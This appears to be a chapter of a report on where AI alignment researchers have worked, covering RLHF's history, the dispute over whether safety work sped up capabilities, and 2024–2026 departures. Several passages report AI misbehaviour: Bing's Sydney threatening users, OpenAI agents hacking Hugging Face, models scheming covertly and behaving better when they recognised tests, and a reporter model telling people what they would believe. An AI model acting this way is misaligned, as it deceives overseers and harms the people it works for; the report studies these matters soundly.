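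In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished companies that try to do good by selling products from companies that do safety research and deal with the wider dangers of AI. He thought the ideal mixture was 75% public good and 25% market.

The newspaper interviewed current and former employees of both companies. By then the companies were bitter rivals preparing to sell shares to the public, so people on either side had reasons to tell the story in their own favour. Still, Amodei's condition about the board suggests that he wanted more control as well as more safety research. These motives are hard to separate, since someone who distrusts a company's leaders will also distrust their decisions about safety.

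OpenAI's prediction about products did not hold for long. By July 2023 Amodei was demonstrating a chatbot, Claude, and describing its business customers.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's alignment research built on the 2017 preference experiment, which several of its founders knew firsthand. Amodei saw two weaknesses in RLHF. First, the only explanation for a model's answers is the average opinion of the people who rated them. Second, raters may reward a refusal because it is harmless, even when it is unhelpful.

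Anthropic's alternative was constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles. The model responds to a request, another copy of the model judges whether the response follows the principles, and training moves the model towards responses that do. People no longer have to rate the responses one by one, and they can read and argue about the principles.

The method therefore addresses part of scalable oversight, but it is less clear that it helps with work people could not judge at all. If a model misapplies a principle, a copy of that model will probably make the same error.

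### Leike, Irving and the rebuilding of OpenAI's team

Paul Christiano also left OpenAI early in 2021. One commenter on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* wondered what alignment research was left there, and another replied that Jan Leike had just joined to lead it. Leike came from DeepMind, where he had worked since leaving FHI in 2016. He kept his ties to FHI, and in 2020 he co-wrote a paper with Armstrong and two DeepMind colleagues on how a system still learning its goal might manipulate the people teaching it.

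Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate with Christiano and Amodei, had by then moved in the opposite direction, from OpenAI to DeepMind. The two moves spread methods between the companies without changing the number of alignment researchers at companies. Leike took recursive reward modelling to OpenAI and Irving took debate to DeepMind, and in 2022 Thomas and Eli listed those methods among the two companies' main approaches.

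DeepMind also recruited from universities. Rohin Shah joined it after finishing his doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016. CHAI is an independent institute by this report's definition, but Shah was a student there, so DeepMind was hiring a new graduate as much as it was taking a researcher from an institute.

### New independent groups

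Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley in April 2021. Beth Barnes, who had tested debate with him at OpenAI, also joined. Their last results at OpenAI had been discouraging because they showed that a debater could build a long argument whose error was almost impossible to locate. An honest opponent might know that the conclusion was false but be unable to convince the judge.

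At ARC, Christiano worked on a theoretical problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows even where people cannot check. Suppose a model predicts what a security camera will show, and a thief tapes a photograph of the untouched room over the lens. The model may have inferred that the room is empty, while a person watching the screen thinks all is well. The obvious remedy is to train a second model, the "reporter", on human-labelled examples to answer questions about what the first one knows.

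Two different reporters would do equally well on those examples. One would answer from the information in the first model, and the other would give the answer a person looking at the screen would believe. Their answers match whenever people are right, and people can only label the cases they understand, so more labels of the same kind would not distinguish the two. Training may even favour the second reporter, because imitating a person's beliefs could be simpler than reporting the contents of a very capable model.

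At ARC, Barnes studied the more practical question of how close language models were to being able to gain power if they tried. She was building tests of what a model could do, whatever its goals, so that companies could decide whether it was safe to make a larger one.

Nate Thomas, Bill Zito and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, another Berkeley non-profit, which also began publishing alignment work in 2021. In its first project, Redwood tried to make a language model continue stories without ever describing violence or making the stories worse. Violence stood in for any behaviour that developers might want to rule out almost completely, such as deceit. The project showed that a small non-profit could still experiment on language models, though it used models that other organisations had trained.

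ARC's founder and Barnes both came from OpenAI, so ARC did draw researchers out of a company. Redwood did not, and Shlegeris, who had worked at MIRI, moved from one independent institute to another.

Thomas and Eli's estimates show the sizes of these groups in 2022:

| Organisation | People |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 35 technical staff |
| OpenAI | 30 alignment researchers |
| DeepMind | 20–25 full-time equivalents on two alignment teams |
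| CHAI | about 20 full-time equivalents |
| FHI | about 20, on all subjects |
| Redwood Research | 12–15 research staff |
| MIRI | 11 research staff |
| ARC | 3 researchers |

These figures are outsiders' best guesses, and they do not all count the same thing. Anthropic's figure includes people who were making its models more capable, and many of FHI's staff did not work on AI. Even so, the figures show that independent research had not disappeared, since Redwood had become about as large as MIRI within roughly a year of its first public work.

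### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, with Leike and Sutskever as its leaders. They set out to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. (The team lasted less than one. Leike followed Sutskever out of OpenAI in May 2024, within hours, according to Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*.)

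The Superalignment team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale. OpenAI already had a similar plan in 2022, which Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland described as using human feedback and recursive reward modelling first and automating alignment research afterwards.

People would have to trust the automated researcher before they could rely on its results, but a system able to find a good alignment method might also be able to propose a bad one that looked convincing. The team therefore planned to develop ways of checking work that people could not easily judge, search models for hidden problems, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

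OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to use over the four years. This was far more than any institute could have offered, but less than 20% of what OpenAI would own later. If OpenAI's total had grown fivefold by the end of the period, the team's share would have been 4%.

The team also funded independent alignment research. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for university laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers, along with one-year fellowships for graduate students. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and one of Anthropic's first investors, helped to fund the programme, which was larger than MIRI's entire spending in 2020. In 2017 OpenAI had itself received money from a charitable funder that hoped to influence its work on safety.

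## Did safety researchers in companies speed up AI capabilities?

By July 2023, safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all helped turn language models into chatbots, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as alignment research. Some people who share these researchers' worries about AI think this work did more to speed up the technology than to make it safe.

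### From summaries to chatbots

Christiano wanted to move RLHF from games to language as soon as the 2017 experiment worked. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls building a prototype in 2017 with Alec Radford, who later created OpenAI's first GPT model. The prototype used an older kind of network than the transformer and did not work well enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a bigger team in 2018, which finished its first language project in 2019.

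That team trained GPT-2 to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise articles. The summarisers mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which raters liked, perhaps because copied sentences are seldom wrong. Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. In 2020 his team trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and raters preferred their summaries to ones written by people. The team also found that, past a certain point, further training kept raising the reward model's score but made people like the summaries less.

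Christiano thought the method now looked ready for real products. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's models, which led to InstructGPT in early 2022.

### How InstructGPT worked

A language model trained only on text from the internet continues whatever it receives. If someone asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests, since a web page could well continue that way. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train it to follow instructions instead, in three stages:

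1. Contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model wrote between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked the replies, and a separate reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model practised on about 31,000 more prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

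The third stage could fail in the way the summary experiment had shown, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives that reply, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability after stage one, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reply that has become ten times as likely as it was after stage one loses 0.23 points. Training therefore favors moving away from the human examples only where doing so raises the reward model's score by more than the penalty.

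Raters preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had gone through none of the three stages. The gap was much wider at equal size. Raters chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to behave.

These figures measure which reply people liked better on the kinds of prompts OpenAI's customers sent. They don't show that the small model knew more than the large one. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI, has suggested that the result was inflated because the model had been trained to please the raters who judged it. That probably explains part of the result, but raters whose judgements OpenAI had not used in training preferred InstructGPT about as often.

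DeepMind and Anthropic built similar systems. In September 2022, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot that could look up evidence on the web. Raters chose between its replies and tried to trick it into breaking one of 23 rules, such as a ban on pretending to be human. After training, it still broke a rule in 8% of these attempts. In its first paper, in December 2021, Anthropic made a language model act as a "helpful, honest and harmless" assistant, mainly by showing it sample conversations. In a second paper, in April 2022, Anthropic added RLHF and found that the training also improved larger models' scores on most standard language tests.

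DeepMind and Anthropic did not release these assistants to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

### Ngo's charge

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021, argued in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that safety researchers did a great deal to speed up AI capabilities. In Ngo's account, safety-minded researchers pushed for larger language models, then used RLHF to make those models pleasant to talk to, and justified both as alignment research. Ngo thinks the line between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result. The essay drew a long online discussion in August 2026.

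Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean producing the opposite of one's stated goal, and he concludes that people who do this should not be trusted with great power. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. The parts of his argument rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | How Ngo knows |
|---|---|
| John Schulman presented WebGPT, a model that browsed the web, as an alignment project | Heard it at OpenAI |
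| Sam Altman argued that faster progress in algorithms would help safety | Heard it in person in 2022 or 2023 |
| People at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route than its game-playing agents | Remembers the argument, but not who started it |
| Dario Amodei defended scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 as a help to alignment | Happened before Ngo joined OpenAI; relies on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* and on what others said |
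| Irving pushed DeepMind into building large language models | Relies mainly on Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* |
| ChatGPT was "WebGPT minus the Web" | A researcher from the team said so |
| Anthropic's assistant papers passed off new capabilities as alignment | Ngo's reading of the papers |
| Many of the justifications were rationalisations | Inference |

Schulman's argument for WebGPT was roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembered telling the people involved that this was a bad argument. Ngo says the argument persuaded several alignment researchers to join the project, including Jacob Hilton and William Saunders.

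The last row is the weakest. Ngo originally claimed that Amodei had failed to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve with size. Ngo withdrew the claim after commenters produced evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano and Hilton had both left OpenAI for a small non-profit, an unlikely move for people seeking money and prestige. Ngo replied that the rewards of working at a leading company shrink after a few years. Ngo also concedes that it may have been reasonable at the time to argue that language models were a safer route.

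Ngo believed Altman when he said that faster progress in algorithms would use up spare computing power and so prevent a sudden jump in capabilities later. Ngo then learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create more of the computing power Altman had described as the danger.

### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Christiano published his defence on 25 January 2023, so he was answering earlier critics rather than Ngo. He argued that RLHF was the simplest plausible way to align a model, and that before 2017 most machine learning researchers thought it impractical to train on expensive human judgements. Debate and amplification also depend on such judgements, he said, so somebody had to get the basic method working first. He added that it would have been hard to persuade other researchers to work on the subtler failures of RLHF before anyone had built it or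 seen it fail.

Christiano thought RLHF mattered little to AI companies' profits at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He also thought companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was worth the money. He compared holding it back to lobbying against a better tax code to keep taxes painful, so that the public resists new ones. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, or a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days).

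Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that. He also asked why, if the method was bound to arrive, no other company had built it in the meantime except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI.

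Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and could hold a conversation, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained only on good sample dialogues would have done about as well, and that Schulman's team would have built something similar without the earlier alignment work. Habryka doubted that the team would have done so, because Schulman cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that he should.

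Ngo sides with Habryka and cites the InstructGPT result as evidence, but wrongly notes that the large GPT-3 in the comparison had been through supervised fine-tuning (training by imitation). The mistake is easy to make because the paper's main chart scores every model by how often raters preferred it to a fine-tuned one. The GPT-3 in the headline result had no such training, so that result doesn't show whether imitation alone would have been enough. Other results in the paper show that imitation made GPT-3 a good deal better and that RLHF then improved it further. Christiano's "nearly as well" therefore looks optimistic, though a decent assistant was possible without RLHF.

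Both sides also argued over Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which insulted and threatened some users. Ngo states as fact that Microsoft had not used RLHF on it. In 2023 Habryka was more careful, saying he relied on another writer's guesses. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, would make a cleaner comparison, since only the second had RLHF. Christiano had seen modest differences between them, but they may also have had different training data.

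One commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's best answers and more to prevent terrible ones. That would fit most of this evidence. It would also make RLHF more commercially important than tests of average quality suggest, because large companies worry most about answers that end up in the newspapers.

Christiano and Habryka turned out to disagree less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. Habryka had been counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano was happy to accept that. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was eight to sixteen. Habryka thought RLHF deserved at least half the credit, which would make its share four to eight weeks or more.

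Nobody can check these guesses, and they were made before most of the spending happened. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If ChatGPT caused even a small part of that boom, the $10 billion guess is too low. But ChatGPT could also have brought forward spending that GPT-4 would have triggered a few months later.

### The overhang argument

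Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would create an "overhang", a stock of unused resources, such as computer chips, that could make AI improve suddenly once somebody learns to exploit them. He thought people would underestimate language models for longer, then invest heavily all at once when they realized what the models could do. He preferred a world where training the first transformative system costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion, because spending has more room to jump in the cheaper world. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when AI is already close to being dangerous, so he wanted that period to last as long as possible.

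An invented example shows what must be true for the argument to work. Suppose a system's capability is the amount of hardware multiplied by the quality of the methods, and both start at 1. The system becomes useful for studying the real dangers when its capability reaches 64 and becomes dangerous at 1,024.

| | Reaches 64 | Reaches 1,024 | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and methods both double every year | year 3 | year 5 | 2 years |
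| Hardware doubles; methods stand still until year 6, then improve eightfold in a year | year 6 | year 7 | 1 year |
| Methods double, and early products attract enough money for hardware to quadruple | year 2 | year 3.3 | 1.3 years |

In the first case, early work on methods brings the danger forward by two years but doubles the time for studying it. This helps if safety work done before year 3 is worth little. In the third case, early work also leads to more spending on chips, so most of the extra study time is lost and the danger arrives more than three years earlier than if everyone had waited.

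Ngo thinks the third case is closer to what happened. He argues that people defended speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on by assuming that another part would limit overall progress, which he calls a "bottleneck of the gaps". They usually assumed this was hardware, until AI's success brought in vast amounts of money to build more of it. Ngo adds that several safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI will improve its own software so fast that hardware hardly limits it.

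A commenter objected that even a software explosion would go more slowly with fewer chips, a large benefit to weigh against the drawback of its starting sooner. Another replied that AI seems likely to start improving itself just as spending on hardware is growing fastest, which is close to the worst possible timing. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, who defended much of Christiano's other reasoning, thought the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

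Christiano now expects AI to advance quickly. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that unless somebody slows AI down, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If he is right about the speed, early work on language models did not ensure a gradual transition, though it is impossible to say whether waiting would have made it more abrupt.

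### Testing alignment on capable models

Amodei had another reason for building large models. According to Hao, he said in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a real conversation about human values. Anthropic made a similar case in its first paper, arguing that earlier alignment research had been speculative or confined to narrow systems because there were no capable general systems to study, and that now there were. Ngo answers that Anthropic was building the assistant it proposed to align.

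Christiano's experience supports Amodei's point that some alignment experiments needed far larger models. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and he was wrong by a factor of about 100. But Christiano also saw that this weakened the case for having done RLHF so early. If the next steps could not work until models were much bigger, he and his colleagues could have spent the intervening years on approaches that worked at a smaller scale.

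Ngo complained that the next steps hardly happened, and that Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI systems instead of finding principled ways for people to do it. The head of Anthropic's oversight team replied that skipping RLHF would have been a mistake, since nobody can tell whether debate adds anything without a simpler method to compare it with. He also thought alignment research would inevitably improve products, because many of their most visible faults are alignment faults. He thought Ngo had shown the downsides but assumed the benefits were close to zero.

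The research had some benefits. Yudkowsky, who had little hope for this style of research, praised the 2020 summary paper because the researchers expected their method to break under pressure and then measured how much it did. Irving, who later left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute, has written that safety work in companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it were often right, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

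### What would have happened without them

Large language models and chatbots would almost certainly have been developed without the safety teams, because the main advances behind them came from researchers with no particular interest in alignment. Google invented the transformer, and Radford's first GPT model was not a safety project. By early 2022 Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, which it had trained without RLHF and had not released to the public.

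It is much less clear when companies would have started using RLHF for chatbots without safety researchers. DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's assistants look like evidence that several companies were converging on the method, but Irving and Anthropic's founders had all come from OpenAI, so the work at the three companies is closer to one case than three. Hassabis has said he expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, and that the raw models were not much fun to talk to without it. On the other hand, OpenAI had published the method, so any company that wanted a better chatbot could have copied it, and some company would have done so once chatbots could make money.

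The push for larger models probably sped up capabilities more than RLHF did. Christiano thought so too. He told Habryka that the big argument against safety researchers' work was their part in training language models, and he has told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2. Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics chips, and it is hard to name anyone else who would have done so in 2020. Mallaby credits Irving's arrival at DeepMind with tipping the balance there towards language models. But DeepMind could hardly have ignored GPT-3 for long after it appeared in May 2020, so Irving may have saved the company months rather than years.

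### What companies have reason to study

Companies had a motive to prefer alignment research that improved their products. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined how such motives affect which topics Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI study. They sorted the companies' published safety papers by topic and asked whether each topic helped a company's reputation, helped it comply with regulation or made its systems more useful. They left out the values of staff and managers, partly because they expected profit to matter more as the stakes rose.

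Better use of human feedback was the largest topic. RLHF and its variants make chatbots more helpful and stop them from offending people, which protects a company's reputation. Debate and amplification, also part of this topic, were too undeveloped to do much for current products, so companies had less to gain from them.

Delaney and colleagues found three topics with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives to study them. One was "safety by design", which means building systems to be safe from the start, for instance with mathematical proofs of how they will behave. Of the three, it is the closest to what MIRI set out to do in 2014. Another was multi-agent safety, the study of dangers that arise when AI systems interact. They thought both might progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities paid for the work.

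The forecast was too pessimistic about the remaining topic, "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to test safety methods on them. In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which it gave a model a hidden objective and had teams of researchers try to find it.

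## 2024 to 2026: institutes close and some researchers leave the companies

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and later declined to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The closure took very few people out of alignment research. FHI's closing page lists eight key papers on AI safety, none later than 2021. The list is only a selection, but it is consistent with the estimate that FHI's main alignment group had about three people in 2022.

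Sandberg thought more work on university politics and relations with the Faculty might have saved the institute, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. Bostrom left Oxford and set up a small non-profit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. The philosopher Toby Ord moved to an Oxford centre that studies AI governance.

### MIRI turns to policy

In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that the institute had chosen to make policy its first priority, public communication its second and research its third. MIRI had concluded that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed before somebody built a dangerous system, so it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. The decision followed from what Soares had written in 2020, when he gave up on MIRI's main programme partly because he expected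 powerful AI to arrive before the programme succeeded.

In June 2024 MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as a separate group that used MIRI's legal status but raised its own money, but they decided against both.

Some of MIRI's supporters found this odd. They argued that a halt only buys time for research, and that theory that takes decades is an obvious candidate for that research. MIRI's staff answered that the leaders thought it was good that agent foundations research existed, but did not have enough hope in it to keep funding it. MIRI continued to sponsor a small amount of other alignment work and hired researchers to study how governments could enforce a halt. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It,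 Everyone Dies*.

The agent foundations researchers did not move to AI companies as a group. The AFFINE network applied for funding on behalf of several of them but won only small grants, and the researchers looked likely to end up applying individually. The research programme that MIRI set out in 2014 therefore continued without an institution dedicated to it.

### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its best-known result was a paper of December 2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues. They wanted to know what happens when people supervise a system more capable than themselves. Since no such system existed, they let a small model play the part of the people. The small model labelled a set of examples, often wrongly, and a much larger model trained on those labels. The measure of success was how much of the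 gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{P_{\text{weak-to-strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the small model's accuracy, $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and $P_{\text{weak-to-strong}}$ is its accuracy after training on the small model's labels. If these were 60%, 90% and 84%, the large model would have recovered 80% of the gap. Burns and colleagues got close to that on standard language tasks, with a method that reinforced the large model's confident answers even when they contradicted the small model's labels. Results were worst on the task that mattered most to alignment researchers, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, which is what a reward model does in RLHF. Simple training recovered only about a tenth of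 the gap on that task.

A few days after resigning in May 2024, Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups, with John Schulman in charge of alignment.

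Citing people who knew the team's work, Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had not delivered the computing power it promised and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics chips. The promise was loosely worded. It gave OpenAI four years to deliver the 20%, and spreading delivery evenly would have supplied only about a fifth of that in the first ten months, so OpenAI could have fallen well short of 20% without breaking its word. But Fortune's sources said it had refused much smaller requests, and Leike made the same complaint under his own name. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it kept the promise.

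After the team collapsed, most of the members whose next jobs are known went to other AI companies, as researchers had when Anthropic was founded. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May to continue working on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu and Izmailov, whom OpenAI had dismissed in April over an alleged leak, also went there. Schulman followed in August but stayed only about six months. Sutskever founded a new AI company, Safe Superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had been dismissed along with Izmailov, started an investment fund.

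OpenAI has since closed two more teams with safety-related names. Its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left to work on policy independently. A small Mission Alignment team, set up in September 2024, ended in February 2026. Neither did much alignment research as this report defines it, so the closures reflect how OpenAI organises internal advice and are weak evidence of how many people there work on aligning models.

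### Governments and non-profits start hiring

On the day FHI closed, the US government announced that Paul Christiano would head AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. He came from the Alignment Research Center, so he moved between two employers outside the AI companies.

Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, left for government. By early 2024 he was a research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. He later became its chief scientist and continued his work on debate there, as he had at DeepMind. The institute's alignment team set out what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate to argue that a system is safe. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, several times as many as MIRI or FHI ever had working on alignment, but most of them test models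 for dangerous abilities or study how to defend against misuse. The institute also pays for alignment research elsewhere, through a fund that began in July 2025 with £15 million and had Anthropic among its backers.

Irving may have left again, as The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) calls him the institute's former chief scientist, but it does not give a departure date or a new employer. In an article for Time, he had just put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%.

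METR began as Beth Barnes's testing project at the Alignment Research Center and became a separate non-profit at the end of 2023. It measures what models can do and examines how companies control them. Apollo Research, founded in London the same year, specialises in studying scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In September 2025 it and OpenAI reported on an attempt to train two models not to scheme. Covert actions in one of them, o3, fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. Some of that improvement may not be real, because the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested and behaved better when they did. Apollo could not have run this experiment without OpenAI, which owned the models and did the training.

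LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is trying to depend less on the companies. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning. His plan, called Scientist AI, starts with a system that has no goals of its own and only estimates how likely statements are to be true. This predictor could then check the actions of a system that does pursue goals, blocking any action whose estimated probability of causing a given kind of harm is above some limit. Bengio now thinks the same predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the guarantees would be so strong in practice. They also point out that matching the leading models is very expensive, so Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

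LawZero started with about 15 researchers. In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed CAN$300 million to it, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That is more than 25 times what MIRI spent in 2020, a year of heavy spending for MIRI. Lack of money was a good explanation for the small size of independent alignment research in 2014, but it is a much weaker one for an institute that can raise this much from two governments. If LawZero builds advanced AI, it will no longer fit neatly among the independent institutes, which by definition do not build it.

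### Three resignations

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He gave the example of hundreds of OpenAI agents that had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought Anthropic had avoided an equally bad incident partly through luck.

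Benton wanted companies to hold AI progress to roughly its present pace, and thought the technical means of doing so could be built. But he did not expect politicians to act while only the companies could see what their newest systems did. An AI company could lose control of a system without the public ever finding out. Outside inspectors like METR might change that, and he left Anthropic because its employees could not be outside inspectors.

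Few people outside the field noticed until Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September. Coxon, who was 27, had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under. Stanciuc (2026) stressed in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call this work fake. Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, relayed reports that Coxon gave up shares that would have become his two months later, and counted more than 115 million views of the announcement.

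Evan Hubinger, who had left MIRI for Anthropic in 2023 and now led its alignment science work, wrote the reply that drew the most attention. He said Coxon was right about what people at Anthropic believed, and estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Hubinger had been Benton's manager and agreed with Benton about the danger, but he stayed at Anthropic while Benton left.

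David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI releases systems, finds problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach guarantees failures, and that they grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection against any one person's mistake. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

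Robinson said that perhaps he should have stayed to fight for a different culture. But he and his colleagues were rushing from launch to launch and seldom had time to consider big changes, so he concluded that much of the pressure for safety would have to come from outside.

OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving security, outside testing and monitoring. The News International reported that in the weeks before, OpenAI had cancelled a model over problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced ones, which is some evidence that it does pause. But this doesn't fully answer Robinson's complaint, because a company that stops after its agents have broken into other people's computers is still learning by trial and error.

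Shortly before Robinson resigned, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reports linking the dismissals to the resignation.

### Bengio's argument for leaving

In an open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio made that case to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" (Bengio, 2026).

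Bengio accepted that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than anyone outside. But he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with a company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship. (Ngo had made a similar charge about RLHF two months earlier.) Bengio also rejected the argument, common among company heads, that they must keep going because China or a less scrupulous American rival would otherwise get there first. He said no company or country was ready to build such systems safely, so it hardly mattered who won. He did not expect regulation to arrive in time either. He saw working somewhere that answers to no shareholders as the remaining option, and said that LawZero and places like it lacked "time, and people like you".

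He also wrote that, because he loved the work, he had told himself for years that the catastrophic risks were remote and that somebody else would fix them. He said he was not judging those who stayed, but asked them to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of the companies' effort.

Bengio was openly recruiting for his own organisation, but a more serious weakness of his letter is that it treats leaving as the same decision for everyone. People who make models more capable at least stop helping the race when they leave. The letter's argument applies to alignment researchers only if their research would do more good elsewhere or does harm where it is. Bengio asserted that companies had given safety research a lower priority, but offered no figures.

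### Arguments for staying

*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) argued that any alignment job a worried researcher turned down would go to someone equally talented who did not care about human extinction. In Halberstadt's view, refusing the job would therefore not slow OpenAI, and would only mean that the work went into patching the faults of present models instead of methods that might carry over to superintelligence.

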